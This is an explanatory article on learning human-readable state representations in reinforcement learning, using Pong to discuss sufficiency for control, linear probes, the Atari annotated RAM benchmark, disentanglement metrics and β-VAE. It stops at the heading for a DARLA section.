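# Learning human-readable state representations from raw observations in reinforcement learning

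## What is a state representation, and when can a person read it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many agents receive raw sensor data, such as camera images or video game frames. To choose well, they must turn that data into an internal description of their situation, called a state representation. In a typical agent, this is a list of a few hundred numbers inside a neural network, and a person can't tell what the numbers mean by reading them. Some researchers try to build agents whose lists a person can read, with, for example, one entry for an object's position and another for its speed. Others try to label the numbers in existing agents.

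The Atari 2600 game Pong is a convenient example because anyone who has watched it briefly knows roughly what a description of its state should contain. The agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down, and a built-in opponent moves the left-hand one. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, which documents the version researchers use today, the agent gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball passes its own. The six joystick actions reduce to moving the paddle up, moving it down or leaving it still.

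### The loop and its formal model

At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets a reward and the next observation. In Pong the observation is one frame of 160 by 210 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 100,800 numbers. The game runs at 60 frames a second, and by default the software repeats each action for four frames, so the agent makes about 15 choices a second.

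Theorists model this loop as a Markov decision process. In this model, $S$ contains every state the environment can be in, and $A$ contains every action the agent can take. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives the reward $R(s, a)$, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. A number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, called the discount factor, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. The word "Markov" stands for a condition on the states: once the present state and action are known, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of rewards from the present step on:

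$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point won 100 steps from now (just under seven seconds of Pong) counts for about 0.37 of a point won now.

The model assumes that the agent has the state $s$. An agent that plays from the screen has only observations, so it needs an encoder, a function $\phi$ that turns the latest observations into a representation $x_t$. The policy uses $x_t to choose an action. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this two-part arrangement with end-to-end learning, where a single network maps pixels to actions. An end-to-end network also has a representation in its hidden layers, but its designers did not specify what it should contain.

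### Why one frame of Pong is not a state

Much of the detail in those 100,800 numbers may not matter. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) labels the variables that 22 Atari games keep in memory. For Pong it lists six: the height of the agent's paddle, the height of the opponent's, the ball's horizontal and vertical position, and the two scores. Other games have longer lists, with 35 entries for Breakout and 41 for Asteroids. Researchers treat quantities like these, which the environment itself maintains, as the true variables against which they check a representation.

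Six numbers describe the frame, but they are not a state because they leave out the ball's velocity. Suppose the ball is at column 80 and row 100, counting rows from the top, and the agent's paddle is at column 140. If the ball was at column 76 and row 98 one step earlier, it is moving four columns right and two rows down per step, and it will reach the paddle's column after 15 steps, at row 130. If it was at column 76 and row 102, it will arrive at row 70. The current frame is identical in both cases, but the paddle has to be 60 rows higher in the second. Subtracting one frame's positions from the next gives the velocity, so the agent can predict where the ball will arrive from two frames, or from one frame and a memory.

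*Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) points out that a single frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its velocity. The standard remedy at the time was to stack the last four frames into one input. Hausknecht and Stone instead gave their network one frame per step and a recurrent layer, which carries numbers forward from one step to the next. Across nine Atari games, it played about as well as the four-frame network. It could also play a version of Pong in which each frame was blanked out with probability one half.

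Even four frames fall short of a state in the strict sense. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, the paper that introduced the Atari games as a test bed, report that fully predicting the agent's own paddle in Pong requires the last 18 actions, because the joystick acts on it nonlinearly. The current version of the environment also repeats the previous action, with probability 0.25, instead of taking the agent's new one. An agent can play Pong very well without tracking any of this, so it needs less than the full state.

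### Sufficient for control

A representation aliases two states when it comes out the same for both. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, define sufficiency by which states a representation may alias. It is $\pi^*$-sufficient if it aliases only states in which the optimal policy acts alike:

$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi^*(a \mid s_1) = \pi^*(a \mid s_2).$$

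It is $Q^*$-sufficient if it aliases only states in which every action has the same value, where $Q^*(s, a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards:

$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^*(s_1, a) = Q^*(s_2, a) \text{ for every } a.$$

$Q^*$-sufficiency is stricter than $\pi^*$-sufficiency, because knowing the value of every action is enough to identify the best one. In Pong, a game ends when one side reaches 21. With the ball and paddles in the same places, the best movement is almost certainly the same at 20–20 as at 0–0, but the expected return differs because only one point remains at 20–20. A representation without the scores can therefore express the optimal policy but not the exact action values. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates these values from experience, is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy on a $Q^*$-sufficient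 representation, but not on one that is only $\pi^*$-sufficient.

A representation that leaves out the ball's velocity fails both definitions, as the two arrival points at rows 130 and 70 show. Rakelly and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose representation omits the colour of the traffic light. They also built a four-state problem to measure the damage, and an agent whose representation merged two states needing different actions earned half the optimal return.

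A representation can meet both definitions of sufficiency and still be unreadable. Take the six Pong variables and the ball's two velocities as a vector $s$ of eight numbers, and multiply it by any invertible matrix $M$. The result, $z = Ms$, keeps all the information in $s$, since $s = M^{-1}z$, and every policy on $s$ has an exact counterpart on $z$. Both definitions therefore treat the two vectors as equally good. But an entry of $z$ might be 0.4 times the ball's height, minus 1.3 times the opponent's score, plus multiples of the other six variables. Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *State Representation Learning for Control*, make the general point that many different representations meet the usual criteria for a given problem.

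The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which fully describe the state of a game, according to Hausknecht and Stone. Bellemare and colleagues gave a simple learning agent all 1,024 bits and every pairwise combination of them, and expected it to do well. An agent using their best set of screen-based features clearly did better in 29 games and clearly did worse in 20. The raw bytes are hard for people to read. Anand and colleagues had to consult commented disassemblies of the games' code to find out which bytes stored the ball's position.

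### What makes a representation readable

A person can read a representation when each component has a name the person knows, each component tracks one thing, there are few enough components to take in, and the policy acts only on those components. A representation can meet any three of these conditions and fail the fourth.

Names come first because they are the least mathematical part and the easiest to take for granted. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat a representation as a means of communication with a particular person, and they describe a game for testing it. The person has a set of knobs, one for each factor they understand, and watches the machine's components while turning them. If turning the "ball height" knob moves one component in a way the person can follow, that component can take over the knob's name. For this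 to work they require each component $m_j$ to have the form

$$m_j = \mu_j(g_{k(j)}, n_j),$$

where $g_{k(j)}$ is a single factor, $n_j$ is independent noise, and $\mu_j$ on average only rises or only falls as the factor increases. Now imagine a Pong component that depends on the ball's height alone but in scrambled order: row 100 gives 0.3, row 101 gives −7, row 102 gives 2.1. It is disentangled, meaning that it tracks one true variable and no other. Nobody could use it as a height. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement covers only the single-factor half of their definition, which is why they consider it too weak a standard for interpretability.

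In their framework, which names are useful also depends on the reader. For example, a doctor can use the word "intraepithelial", but most patients cannot. Useful names also don't have to match what the environment stores. A player might naturally say "the ball will pass above my paddle", though that is not one of the six variables.

A component can have a good name and still track more than one thing. For example, a component labeled "ball height" might equal the ball's row plus the number of points the opponent has scored. When the ball is at row 100 and the opponent has five points, its value is 105. A person who trusts the label will be wrong, and the error grows as the opponent scores. Trained concept models show a less regular form of this fault, called leakage. However, what counts as one thing depends on the vocabulary. The ball's height minus the paddle's height combines two true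 variables, but most people would find it easier to use than either.

A representation can also be hard to read because it has too many features. One feature set that Bellemare and colleagues tried divides the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and records, for each tile, whether each of 128 colours is present. Every feature has an obvious meaning, but there are 28,672 of them. Far smaller numbers can also cause trouble. *CausalXRL* (2026) notes that MuJoCo Humanoid, a simulated walking body, has so many interpretable features that they overwhelm human users. No source gives a threshold, and having few features is not enough to make a representation readable. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels.

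The last requirement is that the policy use only the readable variables to choose its actions. Suppose a panel beside a Pong game shows all six variables, correctly named and accurate to the pixel, but the policy takes its input from a separate hidden layer. The panel then explains nothing about the agent's play. If the policy receives the six variables and also 50 unnamed numbers, the panel may explain only part of it. Restricting the policy to the readable variables can hurt its play, because it cannot use any information they omit. An agent with no memory that receives only the six current positions and scores cannot tell a ball heading for row 130 from one heading for row 70, so it will lose points.

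A representation can meet all these conditions and still give a reader no insight. For example, an encoder could output a single component named "best move", with the values up, down and stay. The component has a name and tracks one thing, and a policy that follows it uses nothing else. It is even $\pi^*$-sufficient. But the encoder has already made the decision, and the reader can't see how. The choice of vocabulary therefore matters too. Components that describe the situation leave the decision to the policy, where a person can follow it.

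### Readable by design, or interpreted afterwards

There are two ways to get a readable state. A designer can build the agent so that its policy receives named components. For example, an encoder can output the positions and velocities of the ball and paddles, and the policy gets only those. Or a researcher can take an ordinary trained agent and look for meanings in its hidden numbers. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, uses the common terms "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" for these two approaches. It counts methods that convert unreadable states into readable ones as post-hoc. Whether the policy then acts on the converted state matters more to someone reading it. If it does, the agent is readable by design, even if the raw input was unreadable.

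Hausknecht and Stone interpreted their recurrent network after training it. They searched for the frames that most strongly activated individual memory units, and found one unit that responded when the agent missed the ball, another that responded to bounces off the paddles, and a third that responded to bounces off the walls. This shows what the units respond to, but not whether the policy used them or what they did on frames that activated them less. Marconato and colleagues call this the problem of faithfulness, meaning that concepts extracted from a hidden layer need not hold the same information as the layer itself. Rudin and colleagues go further and argue that explaining an opaque model can do harm, by giving a false account of it or undeserved authority to it.

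They also argue that interpretable models are not generally less accurate. Their evidence comes mostly from tables of data and image classification, so it does not settle the question for agents that act over thousands of steps. But designing a readable representation usually requires someone to choose its vocabulary before knowing what the agent will need. Interpreting a representation after training avoids that choice, and it is the only option for a trained agent that nobody wants to rebuild.

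An agent can take the right actions for the wrong reason and score well until conditions change. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes Pong agents that positioned their paddle based on the opponent's paddle and lost the ball when the opponent was hidden. If the policy's input is a list of named components, a person can spot the misleading one and remove it.

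A readable state also helps a person predict what the agent will do in a situation it has not met. An older kind of explanation, a heat map of the pixels that influenced a decision, is less helpful for this. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a classifier that responds to a photograph of a red sports car. The map highlights the car but doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the car itself, its redness or its sportiness. Similarly, a heat map that highlights the ball in Pong doesn't show whether the agent uses the ball's velocity or only follows its height, so a person can't tell how the agent will respond to a steep shot, where the two strategies lead to different moves.

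## How can one tell which variables a representation contains?

An ordinary encoder might represent each frame of Pong as 256 unlabeled numbers. The ball's height could be stored in one of them, spread over all of them, or missing. To find out, researchers compare the numbers with the true values of the game's variables. Some tests measure whether all the numbers together determine a variable, and others measure whether a single number tracks it. A variable spread over many numbers can pass the first kind of test and fail the second. A person can read a variable directly only if it has a number of its own.

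### Linear probes

The usual test of the whole list is a linear probe. To look for the ball's height, a researcher first freezes the encoder, so that nothing in it changes during the test. An agent then plays the game, and for every frame the researcher stores the components $z_1, \dots, z_{256}$ together with the true height $v$ from the game's memory. On most of these frames the researcher fits one weight per component and a constant $b$, so that the weighted sum

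$$\hat v = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_{256} z_{256} + b$$

comes as close to $v$ as possible. The remaining frames serve as the test. If the predictions are accurate there too, the representation contains the height, and a weighted sum is enough to get it out.

Predictions of this kind are commonly scored with $R^2$, which compares the probe's squared errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the average. A perfect probe scores 1, the baseline scores 0, and a probe that does worse than the baseline scores below 0.

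Atari games store each variable as one byte, so Anand and colleagues had their probes choose among 256 possible values, and scored the choices by F1. This score combines two rates. Suppose a probe answers "row 100" on 50 test frames and is right on 40 of them. Its precision for that row is 40/50, or 0.8. If the ball was at row 100 on 80 frames in all, the probe found half of them, so its recall is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

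$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62.$$

The variable's score is the average over its values. This score is strict for positions, because an answer that is off by one row counts as wrong, just like one that is off by many.

### The Atari benchmark

Anand and colleagues turned the labels they took from the games' memory into a benchmark, the Atari Annotated RAM Interface, with 308 variables in 22 games. They trained each probe on 35,000 frames, tuned it on 5,000 more and tested it on another 10,000. They removed test frames that also occurred in training, and they dropped variables that hardly ever change, since a probe could score well on those by guessing. Every encoder had the same architecture and produced 256 numbers. The table gives each encoder's mean F1 score on frames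 from random play.

| Encoder | All games | Pong | Small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest value) | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Untrained network | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Prediction of the next frame's pixels | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Contrastive Predictive Coding | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| ST-DIM | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Trained on the labels | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

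The untrained network scores 0.44 because even random weights preserve much of the information in the frame. Any claim that training taught an encoder something must therefore compare its score with 0.44. The variational autoencoder, which learns to compress a frame into a few numbers and reconstruct it, scored lower than the untrained network. The last row gives a ceiling for this architecture, since the researchers trained the encoder and probe together on the true values.

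### Why ST-DIM finds the clock before the boxer

ST-DIM, short for Spatiotemporal DeepInfomax, is a contrastive method: it trains an encoder to tell frames that belong together from frames that do not. Each training batch holds pairs of consecutive frames, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, from different moments of play. The network computes a representation $\phi(o_t)$ of the whole earlier frame. From an intermediate layer it also takes local features $\phi_{m,n}(o_{t+1})$, each of which covers about a sixteenth of the later frame around position $(m,n)$. A learned matrix $W$ turns the two into a matching score,

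$$g_{m,n}(o_t, o_{t+1}) = \phi(o_t)^\top W \, \phi_{m,n}(o_{t+1}),$$

and the loss at each position is

$$-\log \frac{\exp g_{m,n}(o_t, o_{t+1})}{\sum_{o'} \exp g_{m,n}(o_t, o')},$$

where $o'$ runs over all the later frames in the batch. The loss is small when the true successor gets a much higher score than the others. Another loss of the same form matches each patch with the patch in the same place one frame later.

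To pick out the right patch, the encoder has to keep whatever distinguishes that patch from the same patch at other moments, including the ball if it passes through. An autoencoder's training objective rewards keeping the ball much less. If the ball covers 10 of the frame's 33,600 pixels, a reconstruction without it is still right on 99.97% of them. Anand and colleagues give this as the likely reason that methods that reconstruct or predict pixels do badly on small objects. ST-DIM does better, but its 0.51 for small objects is far below its 0.87 for scores, clocks and lives.

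Contrastive training can also miss variables, as it does in Boxing, a game with two boxers and a clock. The time left differs from moment to moment, so an encoder that keeps only the clock can already match successive frames almost perfectly, and further learning barely reduces the loss. Contrastive Predictive Coding, which compares whole frames, scored 0.79 on the clock and 0.04 on the enemy's height. ST-DIM reduces the problem by using patches, because knowing the time doesn't help to match a patch of the ring, but it still scored 0.92 on the clock and 0.38 on the enemy's height. The pixel predictor scored higher on the height (0.42) than on the clock (0.27), since the boxers take up many pixels and the clock few.

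ST-DIM's average score for Boxing, 0.58, does not show how well the representation captures each variable. Anyone deciding whether to trust a representation needs the separate scores, because an agent playing Boxing needs the opponent's position more than the clock.

### Measurements since then

Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations in State Representation Learning*, reported mean F1 scores across 19 of the games of 0.72 for ST-DIM, 0.75 for a successor, DIM-UA, and 0.78 for their own method, DIM-C+. In Pong the gain over ST-DIM was only 0.03. The newer methods also use 16,384 output units where ST-DIM uses 256, and size alone can improve a probe's score. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, found that simple probes predicted the true variables much better from large autoencoders than from small ones. The gain from 0.75 to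 0.78, where sizes were equal, is therefore clearer evidence of a better method than the gain from 0.72 to 0.75.

In 2026 much of the probing concerns world models, which predict what will follow from an action. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two of them, IRIS and DIAMOND, using the Atari labels. In Pong, linear probes recovered the ball's position with an $R^2$ of 0.97 from IRIS and 0.98 from DIAMOND. Breakout was harder: about 0.8 for the ball's horizontal position and under 0.6 for its vertical position. (These are $R^2$ scores, which give credit for near misses, so they don't compare directly with the F1 scores above.)

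Zhang also ran probes on the raw pixels, on an untrained model and on shuffled labels. The raw pixels gave an $R^2$ of −1.31 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, so the models had made that position available to the probe. But for the paddle, the raw pixels gave 0.9989, against 0.9994 for IRIS. The paddle moves along a fixed line, so a weighted sum of the pixels on that line is enough to locate it. Without the raw-pixel control, the paddle would have looked like the model's best result.

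Velocities, which the Atari labels lack, are harder to recover than positions. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three world models on a simulated pendulum, a pole on a cart and a jointed arm. They gave each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Errors were mostly between 0 and 7% for positions and between 3 and 22% for velocities, and models that learned from images did clearly worse on velocities than models that received the true state. When they cut the input of two models from three frames to one on the cart task, the velocity error rose to about 130%, worse than with shuffled labels, as one would expect if a single frame carries no velocity information. Orientation is also hard to recover. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which tests a world model of the same name that learns from images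 without rewards, reports that all three methods compared had trouble with the rotation of a block.

### How strong should the probe be?

A linear probe can fail to recover a variable that the representation contains. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state of the cart task through an invertible nonlinear function, which loses no information. Linear probes then did poorly, while small neural networks still recovered the state perfectly. Trained encoders show the same problem in milder form. When *LiND-JEPA* (2026) probed LeWorldModel for an agent's position in a two-room environment, the mean squared error was 5.12 with a linear probe and 0.23 with a small network. The corresponding correlations were close, at 0.998 and 0.9999, even though the errors differed 22-fold.

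The choice of probe can change which encoder appears to represent a variable better. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compares LeWorldModel with a faster variant on a task with a movable block. A linear probe predicts the block's angle more accurately from the original model's representation, but a neural network probe predicts it more accurately from the variant's.

A strong probe can extract a variable that the encoder did not. If the representation were just the raw frame, a large enough network would still find the ball, so its high accuracy would not be evidence about any encoder. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this problem in a language model by training probes to predict each word's part of speech from the model's activations. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can only memorise.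 A linear probe got 97.2% right on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, while a network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's success on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence about the language model, because it did nearly as well on random tags. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, still presents it as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

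*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that selectivity penalises probes for being good at memorising, and that weak probes make researchers more likely to overlook information. On this view, a linear probe's failure shows only that the information is hard to extract. That is correct, and anyone claiming that a representation contains no information about the ball should try a strong probe first. But readability depends on how hard the information is to extract, since nobody can run a neural network in their head while reading a list of numbers. It is therefore sensible to report results from both kinds of probe, as Zhang did. In Pong, the small network's advantage over the linear probe was at most 0.03.

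Eastwood and colleagues turn this comparison into a score called explicitness. They train probes of increasing capacity and plot error against capacity. Explicitness is 1 if the lowest-capacity probe already reaches the lowest error, and it falls as probes need more capacity to reach that error.

### One component, one variable

A linear probe may draw on all 256 components at once, so its success doesn't mean that any one of them has a meaning. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, test components one at a time. For each component $z_i$ and each true variable $s_j$, they train a small neural network to predict $s_j$ from $z_i$ alone, and they enter its $R^2$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix. The order of the components is arbitrary, so an algorithm then rearranges the matrix to match each component with one variable, choosing the matching that makes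 the diagonal as large as possible. With $K$ variables, two averages sum up the result:

$$\text{diagonal} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} R^2_{ii}, \qquad \text{off-diagonal} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} \max_{j \neq i} R^2_{ij}.$$

A perfectly disentangled representation of independent variables scores 1 and 0.

A small example shows how far this test can diverge from a linear probe. Let the true variables $x$ and $y$ be independent, each with a standard normal distribution. One encoder outputs $x$ and $y$ themselves. Another outputs

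$$u = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt 2},$$

which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. If $u$ is 1.41, then $x$ might be 2 with $y$ at 0, or $x$ might be 0 with $y$ at 2. The best prediction of $x$ from $u$ alone is $u/\sqrt 2$. It leaves an error with variance ½, where $x$ itself has variance 1, so $R^2$ is 0.5. No neural network can improve on this, because for normal variables the best prediction is a linear one. By symmetry, all four entries of the matrix are 0.5. Yet a linear probe that sees both components recovers the variables without error, since $x = (u+v)/\sqrt 2$ and $y = (u-v)/\sqrt 2$.

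Three older scores make a similar distinction. Eastwood and Williams proposed them in 2018, and Eastwood and colleagues restate them in *DCI-ES*. The scores start from a probe that predicts every true variable from all the components. A table $R_{ij}$ records how much component $i$ contributes to predicting variable $j$, scaled so that the contributions to each variable add up to 1.

Disentanglement is high when each component matters for one variable only. To compute it, one turns each row of the table into shares, $P_{ij} = R_{ij} / \sum_k R_{ik}$, and takes

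$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}.$$

$D_i$ is 1 if all of component $i$'s importance falls on one variable and 0 if it is spread evenly over all $K$ variables. The overall score $D$ averages the $D_i$, giving more weight to more important components. Completeness, $C$, applies the same formula to the columns, with the number of components as the base of the logarithm. It is high when each variable depends on only one component. Informativeness, $I$, is 1 minus the probe's prediction error.

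*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced the mutual information gap, which needs no probe. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each true variable, one finds the two components that have the most mutual information with it, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides by the variable's entropy, its total uncertainty. The average over variables lies between 0 and 1. For continuous variables such as $x$ and $y$, one first sorts the values into bins.

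| Score | Encoder that outputs $x$, $y$ | Encoder that outputs $u$, $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on both components ($R^2$) | 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal | 1 | 0.5 |
| Off-diagonal | 0 | 0.5 |
| Disentanglement | 1 | 0 |
| Completeness | 1 | 0 |
| Informativeness | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information gap | 1 | 0 |

The rotated encoder can also arise in practice. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a current training method recovers the true variables up to a linear mixing of this kind. The method cannot undo a rotation, because rotated normal variables have exactly the same distribution as the originals. This also limits what an encoder can learn from images alone. Linear probes on such an encoder work very well, even though its components may mean nothing to a reader.

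A representation can also have high completeness but low disentanglement. Suppose one component equals 210 times the paddle's row plus the ball's row, and every other component is noise. With the paddle at row 70 and the ball at row 130, the component is 14,830, from which a program can recover both rows. Recovering each variable requires only that component, so completeness and the mutual information gap are both 1. Disentanglement is 0 because the component encodes both variables equally. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such scores, likewise criticizes the mutual information gap for not checking whether a component encodes more than one variable.

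Trained encoders are still far from the ideal. On DoorKey, a grid game in which the agent fetches a key and opens a door, the method of Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues scored 0.57 on the diagonal and 0.25 off it. Part of the shortfall came from the door's position, which the agent cannot change and the method isn't designed to separate from the other variables.

### When the scores mislead

All of these scores are harder to interpret when the true variables are correlated. A good Pong player keeps the paddle near the ball's height. If the correlation between the two heights is 0.9, a representation that contains only the paddle's height still predicts the ball's height with an $R^2$ of 0.81. A perfect encoder, with one component for each height, also gets 0.81 off the diagonal for this pair and looks entangled. Similarly, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues note that in their Taxi game a passenger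 moves only inside the taxi, so no encoder can score 0 off the diagonal.

In Pong, random play weakens the correlation between the positions of the ball and the agent's paddle. Anand and colleagues used random play for their main results, and found similar trends with a trained player that took random actions a fifth of the time. But the opponent still follows the ball during random play, and the correlation between those two misled the agents in the study by Delfosse and colleagues.

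Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the scores on encoders they had built by formula, so that the quality of each was known. The mean correlation coefficient, a popular score that pairs components with variables one to one and averages the correlations, failed worst. It approached 1 for thoroughly mixed encoders when the true variables were strongly correlated, and it gave a perfect score to an encoder that kept only one of ten variables. With half as many components as samples, it gave 0.83 to pure noise, since among many random components some will match a variable by chance. The linear probe's $R^2$ was robust to both correlation and noise, but it cannot distinguish a rotated encoder from a disentangled one. Joshi and colleagues recommend using far more samples than components and always scoring a random encoder alongside the real one.

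Every test described so far also needs the true variables. A simulator can supply them but a robot's camera can't, and even in a simulator a probe can find only the variables someone has labelled. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) measured six properties that don't depend on such labels, including sparsity, which is high when few features are active at once. Some of these properties correlated with how well a representation helped an agent learn a new task, but none of them identifies which component represents the ball.

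Finally, a probe may decode a variable that is of no use to the agent or that the agent ignores, and only an intervention can reveal this. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares five versions of a world model on a task in which an agent pushes a block into place. In one version, the representation had collapsed. Its linear probe for the state had an $R^2$ of −6.14, and the agent succeeded in 2% of attempts. The other four versions had probe scores of 0.89 or 0.90, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

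## Does compressing images give readable variables?

Six variables account for nearly everything that changes in a frame of Pong. If a network must compress each frame into a short list of numbers and rebuild the frame from that list, the list might contain those variables. This idea is attractive because it requires only images, without labels.

### From autoencoders to the β-VAE

An autoencoder's encoder turns an observation $o$ into a short representation $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an image. Training adjusts both networks until the output resembles the input. Lesort and colleagues describe an early use in control, in which an autoencoder reduced camera images of a real pole to two numbers that a controller used to balance the pole. They caution that plain reconstruction works only if everything that varies in the images belongs to the state, or if the important features are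 very prominent. Pong's ball is not prominent, which fits the autoencoder's poor result on the Atari benchmark.

Reconstruction alone gives no reason for $z$ to be readable, because the decoder can unscramble whatever the encoder scrambles. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise and a penalty. For each component the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$, and the decoder receives $z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is standard normal noise. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, put an adjustable weight $\beta$ on the penalty. Training maximises

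$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid o)}[\log p(o \mid z)] - \beta \, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid o) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

In the first term, $q(z \mid o)$ is the distribution of noisy representations for the image $o$, and $p(o \mid z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image. The term is high when reconstructions are good. The second term measures how far $q(z \mid o)$ lies from $p(z)$, a standard normal distribution that is the same for every image. It works out as

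$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \left( \mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \log \sigma_i^2 - 1 \right).$$

A component with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image adds nothing to the penalty, but it carries no information. One with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ adds 3.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The penalty therefore discourages the model from encoding information, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. With $\beta = 1$ the model is an ordinary VAE.

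### Why a heavier penalty might separate the variables

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues expected a heavy penalty to push the encoder towards the most compact description of the images. The penalty also favours independent components, because the components of $p(z)$ are independent. If the true variables are independent, giving each its own component meets both demands. But independence can't be the whole explanation, because the rotated components $u$ and $v$ from the previous section are also independent, and each mixes two variables.

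Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, proposed a further reason: some variables matter more to the reconstruction than others. Suppose a good reconstruction needs $x$ to be accurate to within 0.1 but $y$ only to within 0.5. An encoder that outputs $x$ and $y$ can set its noise to exactly those levels, and the terms of the penalty that depend on the noise then total 2.1 nats. If an encoder outputs $u$ and $v$ instead, an error in either component affects both variables, so both components need noise of 0.1 and the same terms total 3.6 nats. The $\mu^2$ terms are the same for both encoders, and a larger $\beta$ magnifies the difference in the penalty.

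If $x$ and $y$ need the same precision, however, the two encoders need the same amount of information. This exception matters for positions. Burgess and colleagues trained a simplified model that received the true variables of small white shapes and learned how much information to keep about each variable. At 3.1 nats it reproduced only a shape's position. It also reproduced size by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. While it kept only position, it divided the information equally between horizontal and vertical position, so their importance doesn't favor separating them.

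In practice, the penalty often helped. On images of a single blob that moved in two dimensions, an ordinary VAE spread the position over four components, with sudden jumps, while a model with $\beta = 150$ used only two.

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues found that a high $\beta$ also blurs the reconstructions and can make the model drop variables that change few pixels, such as the ball's position in Pong. If $\beta$ is so high that the model uses fewer components than there are variables, the variables mix again.

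### Reading a component by varying it

To find out what a component represents, researchers usually make a latent traversal. They encode one image, then vary one component, typically from −3 to 3, while keeping the others fixed. The decoder turns each version into an image. If only the size of the object changes across these images, they label the component "size".

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues tested this on 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares. With $\beta = 4$, horizontal position, vertical position and size each had a component, and rotation had two, which resembled the sine and cosine of the angle. With $\beta = 1$, all but one of the components mixed at least two variables. To score the representations, the researchers drew pairs of images that shared the value of one variable and had a linear classifier identify that variable from the differences between the images' representations.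 The classifier was right 99% of the time with $\beta = 4$ and 62% with $\beta = 1$. They say that components very often align with variables people find intuitive, but that this is "not guaranteed".

A strip can look perfect and still mislead, because it shows how the decoder uses a component, while a person watching an agent has to interpret what the encoder puts into it. Suppose a Pong encoder outputs the mislabelled component from the first section, $z_1$ = ball height + opponent's score, alongside $z_2$ = opponent's score. The decoder can recover the height as $z_1 - z_2$, so varying $z_1$ with $z_2$ fixed moves only the ball, and a person would wrongly label $z_1$ "ball height". Only the strip for $z_2$, in which the score and the ball change together, reveals the problem.

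### DARLA: a policy that acts on the components

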